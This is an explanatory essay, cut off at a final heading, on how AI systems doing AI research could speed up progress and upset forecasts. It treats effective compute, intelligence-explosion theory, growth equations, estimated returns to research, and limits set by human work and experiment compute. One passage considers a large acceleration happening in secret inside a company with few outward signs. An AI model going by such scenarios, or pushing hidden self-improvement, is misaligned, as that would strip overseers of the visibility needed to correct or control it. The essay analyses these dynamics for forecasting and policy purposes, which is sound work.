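# How AI-driven AI development affects the timing and predictability of AI progress

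## How AI progress is made and how it is forecast

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering work that people used to do. It ranges from a coding assistant that fixes a bug to a hypothetical system that runs a company's whole research programme. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from an expert workshop that the leading AI companies already use their best models, often before their public release, to build better ones.

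Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability extend past trends, which come from years in which people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over that research, the pace of progress starts to depend on how capable AI already is.

### What goes into a better model

Developers make a modern AI model by training it, which means running an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until the network does well on a huge body of data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Using more training compute with much the same method usually produces a better model. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made largely by scaling up GPT-2. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation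 and write working computer code. Developers get more compute by spending more money or buying better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but notes that public data since 2024 are scarce.

The other route is better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as researchers find better network designs, training procedures and ways of choosing data. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The measure misses improvements that nobody has a good way to express as a saving in compute. For example, OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training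 it to hold an informative dialogue and giving it a simple interface. Forethought suspects that improvements of this sort have mattered more than efficiency.

Researchers develop better methods by testing ideas, which requires computing power. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses for these tests, as opposed to training or serving the final model. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Data are the remaining input and the hardest to quantify, since the companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on them.

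### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company uses four times as much training compute each year, and its methods become three times as efficient. After one year, its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times as large. Its new model is as good as one that the old methods could have produced only with twelve times the original compute. After two years the factor is 144. If the supply of chips froze, effective compute would still triple every year. A company that received only half the chips it had planned for would need seven to eight months of progress in methods to make up the loss.

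The threefold figure is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3-fold a year for pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, and estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. Using 10 instead of 3 in the example would make effective compute grow 40-fold a year. The multiplication also assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally. One group whose work they cite estimated gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If that is right, a researcher who measures efficiency gains on small models will underestimate the gains for large ones.

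### From assistance to full automation

AI companies roughly divide the work of raising efficiency between research engineers, who build and run things, and research scientists, who decide what is worth building. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks by how hard they look to automate, starting with the easiest.

| Rung | Typical tasks | What people still decide once AI handles this rung |
|---|---|---|
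| Software and hardware engineering | Writing and debugging code, improving performance, managing clusters of chips | Which experiments to run, how to run them and what the results mean |
| Conducting experiments | Implementing a test, gathering data, analysing them | Which ideas deserve a test and what to conclude |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, drawing lessons from them | Research priorities and the division of compute among projects |
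| Strategy and leadership | Setting direction, coordinating whole research campaigns | Only what a company or the law reserves for people |

The upper rungs depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what they show. In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. It said that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. So automation of the lower half of the ladder is well under way, and automation of the third rung has begun.

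Reports from inside the companies give some idea of the pace. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. In a less noticed use, companies now have language models grade the output of other models on a massive scale, a job that once needed human judgement.

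A company's place on the ladder is hard to determine for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automatability from automation. AI may be able to do a job as well and as cheaply as a person, while the company still employs the person because habits or rules change slowly. Toner and colleagues warn that the top rungs, where forecasters would most want data, may yield little of it until shortly before full automation.

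### How a trend forecast works

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a growth rate to past values of some measure of AI progress and extends it into the future, assuming that whatever drove the growth will continue as before. The measure may be algorithmic efficiency, a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score, or a time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

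Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, as Forethought reports. If a capability requires 100 units of training compute today, the forecast for two years from now, after three doublings, is 12.5 units. The forecast is under 4 units at the fast end of the interval and about 30 at the slow end. This range is already wide, though it covers only uncertainty about the past rate and makes no allowance for the process itself changing.

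Efficiency improved at a steady rate while the companies doubled or tripled their staff every year and their stock of chips grew about as fast. Extending the trend therefore also assumes that this growth in effort will continue. Still, as long as people do the research, a forecaster can examine these causes of progress separately from the progress itself by looking at budgets, chip orders and hiring plans.

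Automating AI research makes AI capability one of its own causes. A more capable model does more research, which raises efficiency, which in turn produces a more capable model. An error in forecasting next year's capability is therefore also an error in forecasting next year's research effort, and it carries forward into every later year.

A toy calculation shows how much can turn on this. Suppose that people alone would triple efficiency every twelve months, and that each tripling makes AI good enough to speed up research by a fifth. The first tripling takes twelve months, the next ten, the one after that just over eight, and five of them take about 43 months instead of 60. But good ideas also tend to get harder to find. If each tripling makes the next one require a fifth more work, the two effects cancel and the line stays straight at twelve months, even though AI is doing more and more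 of the research. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down. At the end of the first year all these cases have produced the same data, and a fitted growth rate cannot distinguish them. (Economists write the contest between the two effects as a growth equation, whose outcome depends on the returns to research.)

### From Good to Davidson

The worry about feedback predates these measurements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which quotes the passage, points out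 that Good left a step implicit, which is that the process has to repeat, with each machine designing the next. Good also doubted that he could predict how the later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good was too confident in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that better machines may design still better ones without an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process depends on a bottleneck, an input so necessary that adding more of the others helps little. Good also assumed a machine already better than everyone at everything, so his argument doesn't apply to the period of partial automation before such a machine exists, which is the period we are in now.

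The term recursive self-improvement came later. Forethought credits it to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, while Cunningham and colleagues say its origin is unclear but plausibly Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at developing other processes, when applied to itself, should either level off or explode, and that progress at a familiar human pace was extremely unlikely. People usually pictured a program rewriting its own workings, and Yampolskiy (2015) still surveyed the subject in those terms in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Companies today mostly use one model to help build a separate successor instead.

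The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In the broad sense, it means AI helping to build more capable AI, which then helps more, and Forethought applies it even where people do almost all of the work. AISI notes that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention needed. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in the broad sense but not in the fully automated sense, and this difference accounts for a good deal of confused argument. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with human labour and compute held fixed. "Intelligence explosion" is also used inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while GovAI uses it for years of progress compressed into months or less.

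Economists and forecasters have since tried to quantify Good's argument. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on when AI automation could make economic growth accelerate, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model, an early formal account of how an AI take-off might unfold. Good could only ask whether an explosion would come, but models of this kind let researchers ask how fast the loop runs and which inputs limit it.

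### Timing, extrapolation and sudden jumps

Automating AI development raises three separate questions for forecasters. The first is whether automation makes AI reach a given capability sooner, and if so, by how much. The second is how far ahead forecasters can still trust a growth rate fitted to past data. The third is whether automation makes sudden jumps more likely, meaning capability gains far above what the earlier trend predicted for that date.

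AI progress can speed up without becoming harder to predict. It might accelerate gradually and visibly, so that every milestone arrives early but no single step is a surprise. The feedback loop in Forethought's 2025 analysis is smooth in this way and doesn't require a sudden jump. Extrapolation can also overestimate progress if a chip shortage slows the trend. A single breakthrough by a human researcher could cause a jump without any automation.

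Whether progress seems to jump also depends on who is observing it. If a company releases a model every six months and its internal progress runs steadily at three times the old rate, each release contains eighteen months' worth of progress at the old rate. Staff would see fast but continuous improvement, while the public would see a large jump with each release. Toner and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few outward signs until its systems began to operate in the world.

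### Why uplift is not acceleration

Uplift and the acceleration factor are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human researchers, and the acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A company can have an uplift of 2 even if its models are improving barely faster than before.

In the earlier example, training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output, but progress in methods speeds up by only 50% because the ideas still need testing and experiment compute has not doubled. Efficiency then grows 5.2-fold a year, while training compute still grows fourfold because faster research does not by itself deliver more chips. Effective compute now grows about 21-fold a year,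 or 4.4 doublings. If capability rises steadily with each doubling, the acceleration factor is 1.2.

The difference has a large effect on forecast dates. A milestone 18 doublings away would take five years at the old rate. Dividing that time by the uplift gives a forecast of two and a half years, but in this example the milestone takes just over four.

Acceleration does not prove uplift either, since a company can also speed up by buying chips or hiring people faster. And a large uplift may produce no acceleration if ideas are getting harder to find or the growth of compute is slowing. IFP, an American policy think tank, allows that even full automation might only continue the current trend. In August 2026 it judged that automation was clearly rising but that signs of faster overall progress remained limited: Anthropic's own benchmarking put its latest models on a steeper trend line, while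 Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4- to 2-fold. Those estimates are of uplift, so they are compatible with either benchmarking result.

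## When growth theory predicts self-sustaining acceleration

For decades, economists have studied how industries keep progressing while good ideas get harder to find. Their standard tool is an equation Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run growth.

### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, and in the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the equation is:

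growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises per year. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

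The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how fast ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes easy gains that AI developers have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

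If β is above zero, a team of fixed size progresses more and more slowly. Progress stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, and efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is called the returns to research, r. Efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles if r is 2, while cumulative effort has to double twice to double efficiency once if r is 0.5.

Computer chips are the best-known case of steady progress that has required growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

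### When AI does all the research

Suppose that AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then the number of AI researchers that those chips can run. An improvement that halves the computing each AI researcher needs doubles the number at work, so effort rises in step with efficiency. Replacing I with A times a fixed amount of compute, C, gives:

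growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Higher efficiency now enlarges the workforce, which λ captures, but it also leaves harder problems, which β captures. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and progress fades as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, r is 1 and efficiency grows at a constant rate. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning each improvement brings the next one sooner with no extra people or chips.

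Cunningham and colleagues call the steady case a knife edge, because any small difference between λ and β makes growth speed up or slow down. Under full automation, the straight line that trend forecasters extend would continue only if λ and β happened to be equal, although with r close to 1 the line might bend too slowly for anyone to notice for years.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which equals 2^(β(r − 1)). With β set to 1, the multiplier is 2^(r − 1), which is 0.81 for r = 0.7, exactly 1 for r = 1, and 1.41 for r = 1.5. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes eight months in every case.

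| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 9.8 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Third | 12.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 14.9 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Fifth | 18.4 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Sixth | 22.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Total for all six | 85.9 | 48.0 | 23.9 |

Six doublings, which make AI 64 times as efficient, take about seven years at r = 0.7, four years at r = 1 and two years at r = 1.5. But the first two doublings take 18, 16 and 14 months respectively, and ordinary noise in the data could easily hide those differences. At r = 1.5, the later doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 27 months. That is physically impossible, so some limit that the equation leaves out must eventually slow the growth.

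How fast progress accelerates also depends on β. At r = 1.5, the growth rate would double each time efficiency doubled if β were 2, but would rise by only 19% if β were 0.5. GovAI calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

Sources define r differently. Forethought's 2026 paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses r for 1 + λ − β instead of λ/β. Both versions cross 1 when λ equals β, but with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the first gives 1.25 and the second gives 1.5.

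Forethought also points out that this model describes a labour explosion, in which only the amount of AI work the chips can supply grows. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so Forethought regards the model as something of a lower bound. Tadepalli objects to the same feature. If only the quantity of research labour matters, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

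### Estimating the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimates β this way for several industries, with λ set to 1, so that r is 1/β. For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, nearly all the estimates of r fall between 0.14 and 0.4, though by one of the two measures for cotton, ideas got easier to find. Chips are the main exception, with a β of 0.2 and an r of 5.

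A high r produces self-sustaining acceleration only if the technology being improved also does the research that improves it. Chip progress never accelerated this way, even with an r of 5, because people still had to do most of the research. Denser chips helped by running better design software, as GovAI notes.

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI. They assumed that AI does all AI research and asked whether r would then be above 1. To estimate r, they divided the pace of efficiency gains in several areas of software by the growth of research input in each, and got values from 1 to 4. If that range is right, fully automating AI research would be enough to set off an acceleration even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

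A simple estimate of r varies widely with the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubled every 8 months, and OpenAI's staff has recently doubled about every 10 months. Dividing 10 by 8 gives an r of 1.25, but the ends of Epoch's interval, 5 and 14 months, give 2 and 0.7. The two growth rates also come from different periods, because staff grew this fast only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the efficiency estimate covers mostly earlier years.

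Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a reliable estimate of r only when both rates have been steady for a long time. Erdil and colleagues showed how wrong the estimate can be, using Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of test games, their measure of research effort, grew 23% a year, which suggests an r of 2.4. They got an r of only 0.83 when they fitted the full Jones equation to the two series, allowing for random fluctuations and for a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

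For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each, covering between four and twenty-one years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field, and used Bayesian statistics to see which values of r fitted. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, later made new estimates for three areas of AI, including language models. The newest estimate, Tadepalli's, relies mainly on the fall in the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, because that determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support.

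| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.29 | not given |
| Computer chips | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | not given |
| Chess program | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
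| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several areas of software | Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 |
| AI, mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central estimates for AI are all above 1, though some only just, and most of the ranges include 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from the work of Erdil and colleagues that returns high enough for runaway growth in software are plausible, but the evidence is not conclusive. That still seems right. The estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but we cannot infer its speed from them.

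These estimates have deeper problems than their wide ranges. Nobody knows the right measure of research effort. Counting only people leaves out experiment compute, which has grown at least as fast as staff, so it makes r look too high. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because researchers move into fields that already look promising. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the figures for the American economy and could not rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that the number of researchers had no effect on growth, although the chess data did show an effect.

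All these estimates also come from a period when people did the research. Using them to forecast progress after research is automated assumes that AI systems will duplicate each other's work, and run out of easy ideas, at about the same rate as people.

### Two conditions before full automation

Eth and Davidson's argument begins once AI can do everything. Tadepalli examines what happens while some research tasks still need people, and finds that AI has to improve quickly in both capability and efficiency. Capability here means the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency means the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

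Making AI cheaper and teaching it new tasks can't substitute for each other. If AI becomes cheaper without learning new tasks, the tasks left to people hold back the whole project. If it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1.

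The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table. To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software rather than more compute. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

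On these figures, AI is learning new research tasks easily fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but it may not be getting cheaper fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are too poor to support a probability. The simulations are more useful for showing that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The model assumes that the cost and quality of work on a given task are interchangeable, and it leaves out any shortage of experiment compute.

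### How close AI companies are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out in September 2026 whether today's partly automated research already meets the condition. They express it as a product of three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

For the returns to research they use 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The response of capability to efficiency is 6.5 on this scale, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. (They estimated this from training compute, and assume that better methods and more compute raise capability equally well.)

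The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one more index point raises research productivity. Nobody has measured it directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, or 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

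When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep up the pace. Doubling efficiency also adds 4.5 index points, which roughly double research effort if each point raises it by about 15%. If each point adds less, AI's extra help doesn't fully offset the extra difficulty, and keeping up the pace takes more people or chips.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much uplift each point has brought so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a later survey for the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic engineers put their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

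The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift, and even a true fourfold gain in engineers' output would raise total research output by less, because research also needs other inputs. But the gain per point may have risen steeply. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight 15%, the total would still be close to fourfold, and research would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did.

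The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research inputs still triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which lowers r and raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is good evidence that the feedback was not overwhelming up to mid-2026, but we can't tell from it whether the companies are now above or below the threshold.

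### Faster without being self-sustaining

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress, because it amplifies whatever people and chips add. Let g be the growth rate of research effort that comes from hiring and new chips, and let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of efficiency then settles at:

r × g ÷ (1 − r × s)

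When r = 1 and there is no feedback (s = 0), efficiency grows at the rate g. If s is 0.5, it ends up growing twice as fast, so a trend of tripling every year becomes one of growing ninefold. If s is 0.8, it ends up growing five times as fast. In both cases the growth rate climbs for a while and then levels off. If hiring and chip purchases stopped growing, g would be zero and progress would gradually fade. Once r × s reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, because the feedback can keep growth going by itself.

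The estimate of 9% per index point corresponds to an s of about 0.56. With r at 1, that would eventually make efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help, even though the feedback is well below the threshold. A forecaster who saw the growth rate double could easily mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion. To tell the difference, a company would have to stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress kept speeding up, which no company is likely to do.

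Progress could also get a large one-off boost. GovAI estimates that once AI can do expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, the compute of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If this made efficiency grow ten times as fast, but r were only 0.7 and β were 1, growth would gradually slow. Efficiency would still double eleven times in about two and a half years before growth fell back to its old rate. At the old rate of one doubling every eight months, eleven doublings would take more than seven years. An r below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a few years of very fast progress, and for many forecast dates the size of the first boost matters more than r.

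A self-sustaining acceleration may still stop, because these quantities can change. A shortage of experiment compute or human judgement could later weaken the feedback, and AI may use up the improvements it is best at finding.

### The slower loop through revenue and chips

All of this holds the supply of chips fixed. In reality, a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips, which train a still more capable model. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research, and it could in principle sustain an acceleration even if algorithms stopped improving. That acceleration would be "self-sustaining" only in a looser sense that lets compute grow.

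Cunningham and colleagues combine the research loop with the effects of extra income by adding up three terms. The first is the research loop, r × s in the notation above. The second is the gain in capability when extra income pays for training compute and data. The third is the gain in efficiency when extra income pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. If the three add up to more than 1, progress accelerates. With the estimate of 9% per point, the research loop contributes a little under 0.6, so the two effects of extra income would have to contribute a little over 0.4.

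Nobody has good figures for that part. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to earn rather than what it earns today. If investors lost confidence, chip purchases could fall while models were still improving. AI's effect on the wider economy is barely visible yet. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

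The loop through revenue is also slow. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, as GovAI notes, while getting new chips usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Local opposition can add to the delay, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The delay gives forecasters some warning, because they can see chip orders and building sites before the compute arrives.

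## What could slow the feedback loop or make it uneven

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so extra AI labour always adds to it. But research also needs human judgement, experiments, training runs and data. If any of these is scarce, extra AI labour may achieve little, and the feedback may weaken even while many good ideas remain.

### Work that still needs people

Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work in a research project and does it s times as fast as people did. If the project used to take one year, the human share still takes 1 − f years and AI's share takes f/s years. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of:

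1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does a fraction f of the research and becomes so fast that this part takes almost no time, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that a program's sequential parts limit how much extra processors can speed it up. A company that automates half of its research can at most double its pace. At 90% the limit is 10 times the original pace, and at 99% it is 100 times.

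Under the same formula, the effects can stay small for years and then rise steeply. If the automated share grows by ten percentage points a year from zero, the limit on the speedup is 1.4 after three years, 2 after five, 5 after eight and 10 after nine. In the tenth year, there is no limit. Every halving of the human share doubles the limit, so going from 98% to 99% automation has the same proportional effect as going from zero to 50%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first five years would badly underestimate the last two. If a single new model raised the share from 90% to 99%, research could suddenly go up to ten times as fast, even if AI's skills had improved only a little.

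The steep rise also requires AI to do its share of the research quickly. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of research makes the whole process about 9 times faster, instead of the 100 times faster it would be if AI's share took no time. Time that people spend checking AI's work counts towards the human share.

Amdahl's law assumes that a company can't work around the tasks AI is unable to do. Tadepalli relaxes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With unlimited AI labour, research speeds up by at most:

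(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0, tasks can't make up for each other and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the speedup limits for 50%, 90% and 99% automation are about 6, 370 and 130,000 times. So if tasks can partly make up for each other, the last human tasks are much less of an obstacle. GovAI also cites a growth model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such obstacles. But GovAI says nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

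### Experiment compute

Even after full automation, AI researchers would have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. How much this slows them depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both are set to 1 today, and the factors of one half give them equal weight. σ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort.

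Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises to (½ + ½ × √1,000)², or 266, times its old level. If σ is about 0.7, then ρ is −0.4, and effort rises to only 4.9 times its old level. Adding more labour barely helps, because the labour term shrinks towards zero and effort cannot exceed (½)^(−2.5), or 5.7, times its old level.

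| Research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 | about 25,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The 0.7 figure is an estimate for American manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Economists' other estimates imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

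*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) for AI research itself. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee if compute and labour are substitutes, but the ratio should have changed little if they are complements. The size of the response gave a σ of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

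Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In this version, the compute input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Better algorithms can't raise that ratio, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

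If σ is above 1, full automation leads to self-sustaining acceleration whenever the returns to research exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth without limit requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the true figure was nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would. The assumption also holds the number of frontier-size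 experiments constant, so the data provide very little evidence for the second estimate. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. In the formula above, that value would still allow research to go about 300 times as fast.

Limited compute can prevent self-sustaining acceleration even if it puts no ceiling on the pace of research. If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but only in proportion to labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, leaving about a third for labour. This cuts the effective returns to research roughly threefold, to below 1. Automation would then speed up research a lot at first, but the boost would fade. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by randomly assigning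 compute budgets to research teams.

### Better and smaller experiments

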